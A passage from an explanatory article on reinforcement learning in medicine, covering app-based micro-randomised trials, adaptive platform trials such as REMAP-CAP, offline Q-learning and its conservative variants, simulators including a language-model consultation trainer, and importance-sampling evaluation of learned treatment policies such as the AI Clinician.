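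A wrong insulin dose could kill a patient, whereas a misdirected message does little damage. Insulin dosing would also need a different fallback. A system that sends tooth-brushing prompts can fall back on a coin toss because both options are safe, but one that doses insulin would have to return to a dose already known to suit the patient or hand the decision to a doctor.

### What the app trials found

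The first HeartSteps study was a *micro-randomised trial*, which randomises each participant again at every decision time. It sent walking suggestions with a constant probability of 0.30. Such trials measure the short-term effect of a prompt, how that effect depends on circumstances, and how it changes over time (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*). The HeartSteps team used the data to give the second version's algorithm sensible starting estimates and to test it in simulation. A later HeartSteps trial with 91 users, analysed in *Did we personalize?* (2023), began with a week of fixed probabilities before the algorithm took over. It is harder to establish whether the algorithm then adapted to individuals.

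In Oralytics, each person provided only 140 decisions, so the algorithm pooled everyone's data to learn a single policy. Trella and colleagues then checked whether it had learned anything. They picked 16 situations and, for each one, simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation. One situation was an evening when the person had recently been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. There, the algorithm's estimate of a prompt's benefit rose well beyond what the simulations produced. In another situation, the estimate rose just as much in the simulations as in the real trial, so chance could explain the increase. A rising estimate alone is therefore weak evidence of learning. Because everyone in the trial had the same app, this analysis also doesn't show whether people brushed better than they would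 have without it.

Limiting an algorithm's options can exclude the choice most worth learning about. The trial had also fixed when prompts were sent, based on the usual brushing times that participants gave at the start, so the algorithm could decide only whether to send one. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that brushing came first in 47.6% of the half-days in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed. In a randomised trial now under way, a coin toss decides whether to send a prompt, and the system learns when to send it. Among the first 20 people to finish, the system's planned time fell within the three hours before brushing in 59% of cases, compared with 49% for the times that participants had given. This better timing may or may not lead to better brushing.

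The largest test so far found a modest benefit. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers. One group got no extra messages. The others got a daily message chosen at random, by fixed rules based on a survey, or by a learning algorithm with 12 combinations of theme and time of day to choose from. After one month, the algorithm's group walked 296 more steps a day than the group without extra messages and 218 more than the group with random ones. At two months, the planned endpoint, it walked 210 more steps a day than the group without extra messages, but its differences from the random and fixed-rule groups were no longer statistically significant. The main analysis covered only 7,711 people, 57% of those enrolled. The trial therefore gives reasonable evidence that the algorithm's messages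 increased walking compared with no extra messages, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm chose messages better than random selection did.

### Why live learning has mostly avoided drugs

These apps suit live learning because each decision carries little risk and its result comes quickly. HeartSteps counts steps over the 30 minutes after a decision, and the Oralytics algorithm made about 11,000 decisions across 79 people. An unwanted message usually causes brief annoyance, but too many can make people ignore the app or stop using it. HeartSteps therefore keeps a running score of recent suggestions and becomes less likely to send another when the score is high.

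Insulin acts within hours and sensors can track blood sugar continuously, so an algorithm learning to dose insulin can get feedback quickly. The main obstacle is the danger to patients. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* warns that an algorithm learning by trial and error could prescribe too much insulin and cause dangerously low blood sugar. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* reviews one reinforcement learning controller that learned to handle unannounced meals, but the controller's developers evaluated it on virtual patients.

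Researchers have tested insulin algorithms on real patients without randomising individual doses. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a trial that randomly assigned patients with type 2 diabetes to dosing guided by an AI system or by physicians. Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of another dosing system, for adults with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin several times a day. Such trials can show whether a system doses well overall without requiring anyone to receive a dose chosen to gain information. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of reinforcement learning for controlling propofol, a fast-acting anaesthetic, in volunteers rather than patients.

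### The value of recorded probabilities

When an algorithm randomises its choices, it can save the probability of each one, which helps researchers estimate later how a different policy would have performed. Researchers who work from hospital records must first estimate how likely a doctor was to give each treatment, and the doctor may have acted on something that nobody wrote down. In HeartSteps, the choice depends only on recorded information and a random draw.

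Suppose the app had a 20% chance of sending a suggestion and sent it. To evaluate a policy that would always send one in that situation, an analyst can count the record five times, so that it also represents four similar occasions on which the app probably sent nothing. If the analyst had to estimate the probability and got 10% instead, the record would count ten times, twice what it should. The floor of 0.1 also prevents any single decision to send a suggestion from counting more than ten times.

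HeartSteps also uses the recorded probabilities during learning. Liao and colleagues code each choice as 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract the probability of sending. If that probability is 0.3, the result is 0.7 for a suggestion and −0.3 for none, which averages to zero over many choices. So anything that affects walking regardless of the suggestion, such as rain, cancels out on average. The estimated effect of a suggestion stays unbiased even if the algorithm's model of ordinary walking is wrong, as long as its model of the effect is right.

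All this requires careful record-keeping. For example, when an Oralytics phone used an old schedule, the relevant probability was the one from the day the system made that schedule. Published descriptions can be unclear. Lee and colleagues define ε as the probability of a random choice and set it at 0.7 or 0.8, but they also write that a lower ε means more exploration. Depending on which statement is right, the algorithm chose at random either 70–80% or 20–30% of the time. Anyone reusing the data would need the saved probabilities to find out.

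### REMAP-CAP and the dispute over adaptive allocation

Doctors have accepted a limited form of live learning for some serious illnesses. In *response-adaptive randomisation*, patients usually have equal odds of being assigned to each treatment at the start of the trial. Investigators then shift the odds towards treatments that are doing better at interim analyses, as *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* explains. REMAP-CAP, an international trial for patients with severe pneumonia, uses this method, according to *Operationalisation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 trials*. The trial groups alternative treatments that a patient cannot receive together into domains, and a patient can enter several domains at once.

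*The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* reports that REMAP-CAP has recruited more than 13,000 patients from over 300 hospitals since 2016, and that nearly half of them entered more than one domain. One domain, which compared drugs that dampen the immune response in COVID-19, ran in 133 hospitals in nine countries, according to *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19*. REMAP-CAP compares a few treatments that specialists have already judged worth testing, which is much less ambitious than learning a new dose for every state of every patient.

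Critics note that improvements in care during a trial can create false differences between treatments. For example, a trial might compare two equally good treatments while better general care raises survival from 60% among the first 100 patients to 80% among the next 100. The first 100 are split evenly, but treatment A happens to look better, so 80 of the next 100 receive it. Overall, 94 of the 130 patients on A survive (72%), compared with 46 of the 70 on B (66%). The difference arises only because a larger share of A's patients arrived after care had improved.

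*Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (2019) proposes keeping the odds constant within each block of patients and changing them only between blocks. Comparing patients within each block would show no difference between the treatments in this example, because survival on both is 60% in the first block and 80% in the second. Robertson and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as the allocation becomes more uneven. They find that designs are much more robust if they protect the share of patients in the control group or rule out extreme odds. Statistical corrections can help other designs, with some loss of power.

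The other main complaint is the loss of statistical power. *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses* gives an example with 150 patients in five stages and success rates of 30% and 70%. Equal allocation detects the difference 99% of the time, while a strongly adaptive rule detects it about 80% of the time. When the difference is as large as these 40 percentage points, defenders can reasonably answer that the adaptive trial still meets the usual target of 80% and gives more of its participants the better treatment. Most differences are far smaller, and to detect them an adaptive trial of this kind would need more patients than one with equal allocation. The extra benefit to participants may justify a longer wait for results if the disease is rare, but if it is common, most of the people who need the answer are outside the trial and go on receiving the worse treatment until the results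 are reported.

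## Learning from records without new experiments

Adaptive trials such as REMAP-CAP compare a few treatments, while hospital databases hold the results of hundreds of thousands of decisions that doctors have already made. Offline reinforcement learning uses these records without exposing anyone to an experimental dose. Its main weakness is that it tends to recommend treatments that the records contain almost no information about.

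### Q-learning on a fixed dataset

The AI Clinician's developers first estimated how likely each treatment was to move a patient from one state to another, then solved the Bellman equation. *Q-learning* skips the first stage and learns action values directly from individual records. Each record has a state $s$, the treatment $a$ that the patient received, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The algorithm starts with a guess for every action value, draws a record at random and makes the update

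$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\,\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

where η, the learning rate, sets how far one record can move the estimate. Suppose that $Q(s,a)$ is 50, η is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The record shows no reward, and the patient moved to a state where the best treatment has an estimated value of 80. The target in square brackets is 79.2, so the estimate rises to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 79.2, or about 52.9. The algorithm goes through the records many times until the estimates settle. The learned policy then gives the treatment with the highest value in each state.

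The maximum in this formula covers every treatment, including those that no doctor gave in state $s'$. If the algorithm stores its values in a table, an untried treatment keeps its initial guess. If it uses a neural network, the network estimates the untried treatment's value from data on other states and treatments. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*.

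An algorithm can also overrate a treatment that few patients received, because their average outcome may be high by chance. Suppose that 20% of patients die whatever dose they receive, so that every dose has a true value of 60 on the AI Clinician's scale of +100 for survival and −100 for death. The average for a dose that 400 patients received will usually fall within 8 points of 60. For a dose that only four patients received, there is a 41% chance that all four survived, giving an average of 100. If there are ten such doses, the chance that at least one has an average of 100 is over 99%, and the algorithm will rank it above the dose that 400 patients received.

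The same thing happens when all the estimates are equally noisy. Suppose that 25 treatments are equally good and that each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is right on average, with a 2.5% chance of being more than 1.96 too high. But the chance that at least one of the 25 is that far out is 47%. The average size of the largest error is

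$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\cdot 25\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{24}\,dx\approx 1.97$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The best-looking treatment therefore appears about 2 units better than it is. With 5 treatments the figure would be 1.2, and with 100 it would be 2.5, so a finer choice of doses makes the problem worse.

### How the error spreads to earlier decisions

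Each Bellman update uses the highest estimated value in the next state, so it also includes that state's overestimate. In the example with 25 treatments, the value of the last decision is about 2 units too high. The error for the decision before it is 0.99 × 2 + 2, or almost 4. In a trajectory of 14 decisions, the value of the first is about 26 units too high, and as the number of decisions grew, this error would approach 200. This assumes new, independent errors at every step.

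Fujimoto and colleagues derive an exact expression for a fixed policy π. Let $P_B$ be the transition probabilities that the dataset implies, $V_B^{\pi}$ the values calculated from them, and $e(s,a)$ the true action value minus the calculated one. Then

$$e(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\bigl[P(s'\mid s,a)-P_B(s'\mid s,a)\bigr]\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V_B^{\pi}(s')\bigr]+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,e(s',a')$$

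The error in a treatment's estimated value has two terms. The first is the error from having too few records of that treatment in the patient's current state. The second is the discounted average of the errors at the states that follow. The estimated value of a dose with thousands of records can therefore still be badly wrong if the dose leads to states where the policy chooses a treatment that doctors hardly ever tried.

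Fujimoto and colleagues used a simulated hopping robot to show how learning only from records can fail. They trained two copies of an algorithm on the same data, but only the first copy chose the robot's movements. The second, which only learned from the records, did much worse in every trial. When they trained the algorithm on records from an expert controller, it soon began to choose movements that the expert would not have made, and its value estimates grew out of control. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure on Atari video games, where standard algorithms scored below the policy that had produced their data.

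In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) used records of 1.3 million visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit, the doctor could leave the treatment alone, change a dose or start one of ten types of drug. The researchers trained a double deep Q-network, which uses one neural network to choose the best next treatment and another to estimate its value, to reduce overestimation. Its recommendations matched the doctors' choices in only 1.5% of visits. Among patients whose kidneys were too weak for metformin, a common diabetes drug, it recommended starting metformin in about 10% of visits, while doctors had started it in 0.4%.

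### Three ways to keep the algorithm near the data

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* rules out treatments that doctors rarely gave. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, write the version for a fixed list of treatments as

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a:\;b(a\mid s)\,\ge\,\tau}Q(s,a)$$

where $b(a\mid s)$ is the estimated probability that doctors give treatment $a$ in state $s$, and τ is a threshold. The maximum inside the Bellman update needs the same restriction, as *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) describes, or the values of excluded treatments would still affect earlier decisions.

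The method assumes that $b$ is accurate and that any treatment above the threshold has enough data. With τ at 0.05, a treatment needs only 13 records to pass in an AI Clinician state of average size. If a fifth of patients die, the average return from 13 patients has a standard error of about 22 points on the AI Clinician's scale, so a permitted treatment can still look much better than it is. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a batch-constrained policy does at least as well as the policy that generated the data, from any state in the data. But the proof requires each treatment to have the same result every time in a given state, which is not true of patients.

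*Conservative Q-learning* keeps every treatment on the list but lowers the values of those with little support. In the version that Nambiar and colleagues used, the algorithm minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\sum_a b(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Bigr]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\bigr]$$

where the averages run over the records. The last term is ordinary Q-learning, with $y$ as the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. The logarithm is close to the highest value in the state, so minimising it pushes down whichever treatments look best. The sum after it pushes up the treatments that doctors used, and λ sets the strength of both. With a table of values and the target held fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives

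$$Q(s,a)=\bar y(s,a)-\lambda\left(\frac{p(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}-1\right),\qquad p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average target and $p$ is a set of probabilities that favours high-value treatments. Suppose λ is 1 and doctors gave a treatment 2% of the time, but $p$ gives it 20%. The method lowers its value by 9. A treatment that doctors gave 60% of the time and that has a $p$ of 50% gains about 0.2. For a treatment that doctors never gave, nothing in the data opposes the downward push.

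The penalty is based on the assumption that estimates for unusual treatments are unreliable, but its size depends on a treatment's share of the records rather than on how many records it has. A treatment chosen in two per cent of a million decisions has 20,000 records, enough for a precise estimate, yet it receives the same penalty as one chosen in two of a hundred decisions unless the researchers reduce λ.

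*Implicit Q-learning*, which Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids using the value of any treatment that is missing from the data. It replaces the maximum with a state value $V(s)$ that it fits only to recorded treatments, by minimising two losses:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Bigl[\bigl|\kappa-\mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\bigr|\,\bigl(Q(s,a)-V(s)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')}\Bigl[\bigl(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

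The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. With κ at 0.5, $V(s)$ is the average value of the treatments doctors gave. As κ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best treatment they gave. For example, if half the patients in a state received a treatment worth 80 and half received one worth 40, $V(s)$ is 60 at κ = 0.5 and 76 at κ = 0.9. If only a tenth received the better treatment, $V(s)$ is 60 at κ = 0.9. The final policy imitates the recorded treatments, weighting each by $e^{\beta[Q(s,a)-V(s)]}$ with β > 0, so higher-value treatments count for more.

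This works only if doctors gave good treatments reasonably often in the relevant states. Moving κ closer to 1 makes better use of good treatments that doctors rarely gave, but the method is then more likely to overrate a treatment that had a lucky result.

### Why caution preserves doctors' shared errors

A cautious algorithm can still improve on ordinary practice by combining good decisions from different doctors. If one doctor gives fluids early and another reduces vasopressors at the right time, the algorithm can learn to do both, even if no patient in the records received both. But it cannot tell from how often a drug is used alone whether doctors avoid it because it is dangerous or neglect it out of habit.

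Nambiar and colleagues' diabetes data show the difficulty of learning from records. Doctors left treatment unchanged in 51.2% of visits where the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was above the 7% target. The researchers suggest this could reflect clinical inertia, a failure to step up treatment because doctors lack time or expertise. They compared how often each policy would raise a dose or add a drug for these patients. They also tried resampling the records so that every treatment appeared equally often in training.

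| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Stepped up treatment when HbA1c was above 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning, λ = 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% |
| Conservative Q-learning, λ = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning with resampling | 41.3% | 76.1% |
| DDQN | 1.5% | 97.5% |

With the full penalty, conservative Q-learning stepped up treatment slightly less often than the doctors did. Nambiar and colleagues estimated from the records that the versions with a weaker penalty or resampling would produce better outcomes, but such estimates become less reliable as a policy moves away from what doctors did. Some of the doctors also had good reasons to wait, for example when a frail patient might faint from low blood sugar. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how far to rely on the doctors' judgement, and researchers cannot decide that from the records alone.

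### Warning of dead ends

Avoiding the worst treatments may require less from the data than finding the best one. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a *medical dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. They propose avoiding each treatment in proportion to its chance of leading to such a state.

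This becomes a reinforcement learning problem with a reward of −1 for death, 0 for everything else and no discounting. The best achievable action value, $Q_D^*(s,a)$, then lies between −1 and 0. Without the minus sign, it is the lowest probability of death that any later treatment could achieve. The chance of entering a dead-end cannot be higher than that, so a policy is secure if

$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D^{*}(s,a)$$

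Suppose a dose leads 30% of the time to a dead-end, where death can no longer be prevented, and patients who avoid the dead-end still have a 10% risk of death under the best later care. The risk of death after this dose is then at least 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, so the policy may choose it at most 1 − 0.37 = 63% of the time. A doctor would more naturally use the 37% risk as a warning than as a limit on how often to give the dose.

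Fatemi and colleagues found dead-ends in the records of patients with sepsis, as well as differences between the secure treatments and those that doctors gave. However, the records show only that patients died under the treatments they received, so a state may look like a dead-end because nobody tried the treatment that would have worked. The algorithm can also miss real dead-ends if it overestimates how well later treatments would work and therefore underestimates the risk of death.

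### Offering a set of treatments

A *set-valued policy* gives the doctor several treatments of similar estimated value to choose from. Shengpu Tang and colleagues developed a version for clinical use in 2020. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the policy can offer

$$A(s)=\bigl\{a:\;Q(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)\max_{a'}Q(s,a')\bigr\}$$

where ζ is the fraction of the best value that the designers are willing to give up. If the best treatment has an estimated survival rate of 80% and ζ is 0.05, the set includes every treatment with an estimate of at least 76%. The doctor can then take account of things that the database leaves out, such as the patient's wishes or how the patient looks.

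The set also gives less weight to small differences that may be noise. In the example with 25 equally good treatments, a margin of 2 units below the highest estimate would include about half of them, whereas an ordinary policy would select only one. But a wide margin can harm patients when the differences are real. A four-point drop in survival means four more deaths per 100 patients. If doctors lost 5% of the achievable value at each of 14 steps, the patient would have about half the best possible chance of survival. The algorithm can account for these accumulating losses by using the lowest value in the next state's set, rather than the highest, in its Bellman update. Even so, the set can include a harmful treatment whose value the algorithm has overestimated.

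### Training in simulators

In a simulator, an algorithm can try any treatment without harming anyone, and researchers can run as many simulated patients as their resources allow. Simulators suit antibiotic prescribing because each prescription affects the resistance that later patients face. *abx_amr_simulator* (2026) notes that these long-term effects are hard to measure from observational data, partly because unrecorded sources such as farming also expose people to antibiotics. Its simulator lets researchers add noise, bias and delay to the information the algorithm receives.

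*Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (Liu, 2026) modelled a ward with 200 places over 30 days, in which susceptible and resistant bacteria competed inside each patient and could spread to others. The algorithm chose among antibiotics that differed in strength, cost and effect on resistant bacteria. Its reward combined cures, resistance, cost and side effects. In 50 test runs, the average resistant fraction at the end was 48.24%, compared with 62.63% under random prescribing, and the cure rate among infected patients was 48.18%, compared with 32.85% under random prescribing.

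Doctors match antibiotics to infections, so a comparison with random prescribing does not show that the algorithm would improve on ordinary care. The policy Liu trained with the heaviest penalty for resistance ended with more resistance and fewer cures than the others. A stronger penalty therefore does not guarantee the result its designer wants, even when the simulator is completely accurate.

Some researchers build simulators from patient records. Chang and Kuo (2026) built one for mechanical ventilation in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* and used it to compare seven offline algorithms. Such a simulator must predict what happens under settings that doctors never used. An algorithm that searches it for the highest reward will tend to find settings where the predictions are too favourable, so extrapolation error returns in another form. The same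 error can mislead researchers who also use the simulator to evaluate the policy.

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, trains a language model to conduct a whole medical consultation by text. The project generated about 57,000 cases and used a second language model to play the patients. In one case, a woman's lips are swollen because of her blood pressure drug, lisinopril, which she will name only if asked directly. The trainee model can exchange up to 60 messages with the patient before it submits a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A third model grades the consultation. Management and diagnosis account for five-ninths of the main score, with deductions for dangerous advice and for conversations of more than 30 turns. The trainee attempts each case several times, and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that case.

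On 200 new cases with evasive or misleading patients, training raised the share of good diagnoses from 81.0% to 88.0%. The model missed warning signs in 31.5% of these cases, down from 45.5%. It still recommended something unsafe for the particular patient in 16.5% of cases, down from 21.5%, but this difference could be due to chance. The share of cases it treated as less urgent than they were hardly changed, going from 4.0% to 4.5%.

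These figures come from the same grading system that supplied the training reward, and Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased towards the trained model. The ratings by doctors are better evidence, because the doctors did not know which model was which. They preferred the trained model to the original in 87.6% of 97 cases. On two sets of cases from AgentClinic, an outside benchmark, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.2 and 6.5 percentage points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

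ResidencyRL provides evidence that a model can learn to ask better questions and write better plans through simulated practice. It cannot show that the plans would make patients healthier, because the simulator does not model how the body responds to treatment. The grader compares each plan with an answer already in the case, so training cannot reveal that a different treatment works better. A related project, *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), tested its model with clinicians playing the patients. This checks whether the skills carry over to conversations with people, but it does not measure treatment outcomes.

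*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that a better average score can hide worse performance on rare cases with serious consequences. This can happen in a simulator as well as with real patients.

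## Estimating a policy's value by reweighting past patients

Before doctors act on a learned policy, someone has to use past records to estimate how well it would work. *Importance sampling* gives past patients more weight if their treatment resembled what the policy would have given, and less or none if it didn't. The weighted average of their returns estimates the policy's value. The HeartSteps example, in which one record counted five times, applied the same idea to a single decision.

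### Why the unknown patient dynamics cancel

Let $h$ be a trajectory with $H$ decisions. Its probability under the learned policy π is

$$p_\pi(h)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $p(s_1)$ is the chance that a patient starts in state $s_1$. The factors $P$ describe how patients respond to treatment, which nobody knows exactly. Under the clinicians' policy $b$, the trajectory's probability has the same factors, except that $b$ replaces π. Dividing one by the other gives the *importance weight*:

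$$w(h)=\frac{p_\pi(h)}{p_b(h)}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The starting state and every $P$ cancel, because a patient's body responds to a dose the same way no matter who chose it. An analyst therefore needs only two probabilities for each decision and no model of the illness. This holds only if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome.

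Suppose a patient's treatment involved two decisions. In similar cases, doctors choose the first treatment he received 50% of the time and the second 25% of the time, while the learned policy would choose them 80% and 50% of the time. His weight is (0.8/0.5) × (0.5/0.25) = 3.2. He represents himself and about two other patients whom the learned policy would have treated this way but doctors treated differently.

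If $G(h)$ is the return, then

$$V^\pi=\sum_h p_\pi(h)\,G(h)=\sum_h p_b(h)\,w(h)\,G(h)$$

The last sum is an average over patients whom doctors treated, so the records can supply an estimate of it.

### Three versions of the estimator

The *ordinary* estimator multiplies each patient's return by the weight and divides the total by the number of patients, $n$. The *weighted* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead:

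$$\hat V_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iG_i\qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose four patients have weights of 3.2, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the second dies. On the AI Clinician's scale of +100 for survival and −100 for death, without discounting, the weighted returns add up to 300. The ordinary estimate divides this by the number of patients (300/4 = 75), and the weighted estimate divides it by the sum of the weights (300/5 = 60). If all four had survived, the ordinary estimate would have been 125, although no policy can score more than 100, and the weighted estimate would have been 100.

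The ordinary estimator is unbiased if the weights are correct, which means that its errors would average out to zero over many datasets. But any single estimate can be far from the true value. The weighted estimator usually varies much less and always stays between the lowest and highest returns in the data. It is biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of patients grows. With a single patient, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's return whatever the learned policy is, so on average it measures the value of the clinicians' policy.

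*Per-decision* importance sampling uses the fact that a later treatment cannot affect an earlier reward. It weights each reward only by the decisions up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{per-decision}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H_i}\gamma^{t-1}\left[\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}{b(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}\right]r_{i,t}$$

The per-decision method weights each reward by the product of the ratios up to that decision. The estimate remains unbiased because the ratios for later decisions average to 1. In insulin dosing, where a reward might come every few hours for blood sugar in the right range, the early rewards have fairly steady weights because they multiply only a few ratios. The method doesn't help with a policy like the AI Clinician's, because the only reward comes at the end and needs the full product. Analysts can also divide by the sum of the weights at each step,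 which combines the per-decision and weighted methods.

### Twenty decisions and the effective sample size

A *deterministic* policy gives exactly one treatment in each state. If a doctor departed from it even once, the product contains a zero, so the patient gets zero weight. Suppose treatment involves 20 decisions and doctors choose the learned policy's treatment half the time, independently at each one. Only 0.5²⁰ of patients, or about one in 1.05 million, match the policy at every decision, and each of them has a weight of about 1.05 million. A database of 10,000 patients has a 99% chance of containing no match. If it contains one, and that patient survived, the ordinary estimate is about 10,500, although the maximum possible value is 100.

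At 90% agreement, the matching share is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so each match has a weight of about 8.2. The same database would contain about 1,216 matches. If 20% of these patients died, the weighted estimate would have a standard error of 2.3 points, equivalent to just over one percentage point of mortality, which would be precise enough to be useful.

The *effective sample size* expresses this loss as a number of patients. Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gives the usual formula:

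$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ when all patients have equal weight and is close to 1 when one patient has nearly all the weight. For the four patients above, it is 25/11.58, or about 2.2. With an effective sample of 25 patients and 20% mortality, the standard error of the death rate is 8 percentage points, so a policy would have to lower the death rate by about 16 percentage points, or two standard errors, before the difference was clearly distinguishable from chance.

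A large effective sample size means that no small group of patients dominates the estimate, but the weights may still be wrong. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) shows this in simulations of a related problem, reweighting a trial's participants to resemble the wider population. As the two groups grew less alike, the effective sample size fell from 828 to 134 with the method that corrected properly for the difference. It fell only from 899 to 644 with weights from a simpler model, because that model corrected too little.

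### Overlap

Reweighting can evaluate a treatment only if doctors gave it to some similar patients, even if rarely. This is the *overlap* condition, which requires $b(a\mid s)>0$ wherever $\pi(a\mid s)>0$. Suppose the learned policy would give a very high vasopressor dose to the sickest fifth of patients, and no doctor ever did. Those patients would all have a weight of zero, so the weighted estimate of the policy's value would reflect only the survival of the healthier four-fifths. The average weight before any rescaling should be close to 1, so a value of about 0.8, as in this example, is a warning sign.

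A learning algorithm is most likely to go wrong where the records have this kind of gap. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained policies on sepsis records, and the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the records included almost no very sick patients who were left untreated, the algorithm estimated that a treatment doctors hardly ever chose might do better.

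Overlap can also hold in theory but fail in a particular dataset. If doctors give a treatment once in 10,000 cases, its probability is above zero, but a hospital's database may contain no examples of it.

### The AI Clinician's evaluation and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to compare the AI Clinician with doctors, and concluded that the value of its treatments was "on average reliably higher" than that of the doctors' treatments. They also found that mortality in the separate test database was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations.

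Gottesman and colleagues had published their warning about both kinds of evidence a few months earlier. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote it. The group set up almost the same task, with data from 19,275 sepsis patients in the Boston database. They split the data at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluating it on the rest.

On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a treatment history that matched the learned policy throughout. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay includes fewer treatment decisions that could differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always gave the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients, with an average stay of six steps. If the matching patients' weights differ, the effective sample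 size is even smaller than the number of matching patients.

The ordinary estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. The weighted ones were plausible, but they varied so much that Gottesman and colleagues could not confidently distinguish the learned policy from the alternatives. By one weighted estimate, the best policy was never to give fluids or vasopressors. That policy's score came only from patients whom doctors had left untreated, most of whom were not very ill. In principle, a few severely ill patients who went untreated would have had enormous weights and corrected this bias, but a sample of this size contained too few of them.

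A different method, which calculates values from a model of how patients move between states, produced steadier but impossible estimates. Gottesman and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, so a policy under which every patient survived a typical 13-step stay would be worth about 51. The model's estimate was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in about seven steps.

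They also tested the argument that patients do best when their doctors agree with the algorithm. A plot of mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual dose was U-shaped, and mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. But a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone produced much the same shape, so it is not evidence that the recommendations are good. Most dose levels were tiny compared with the largest doses, so the gap was often roughly equal to the actual dose. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap whether or not the recommendations are good.

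The recommendations themselves were unstable. In a simpler version with 100 states instead of 750, restarting the clustering algorithm from a different random point produced policies that agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Even a precise estimate of one policy's value would therefore be little help in judging the next policy that the same procedure produced.

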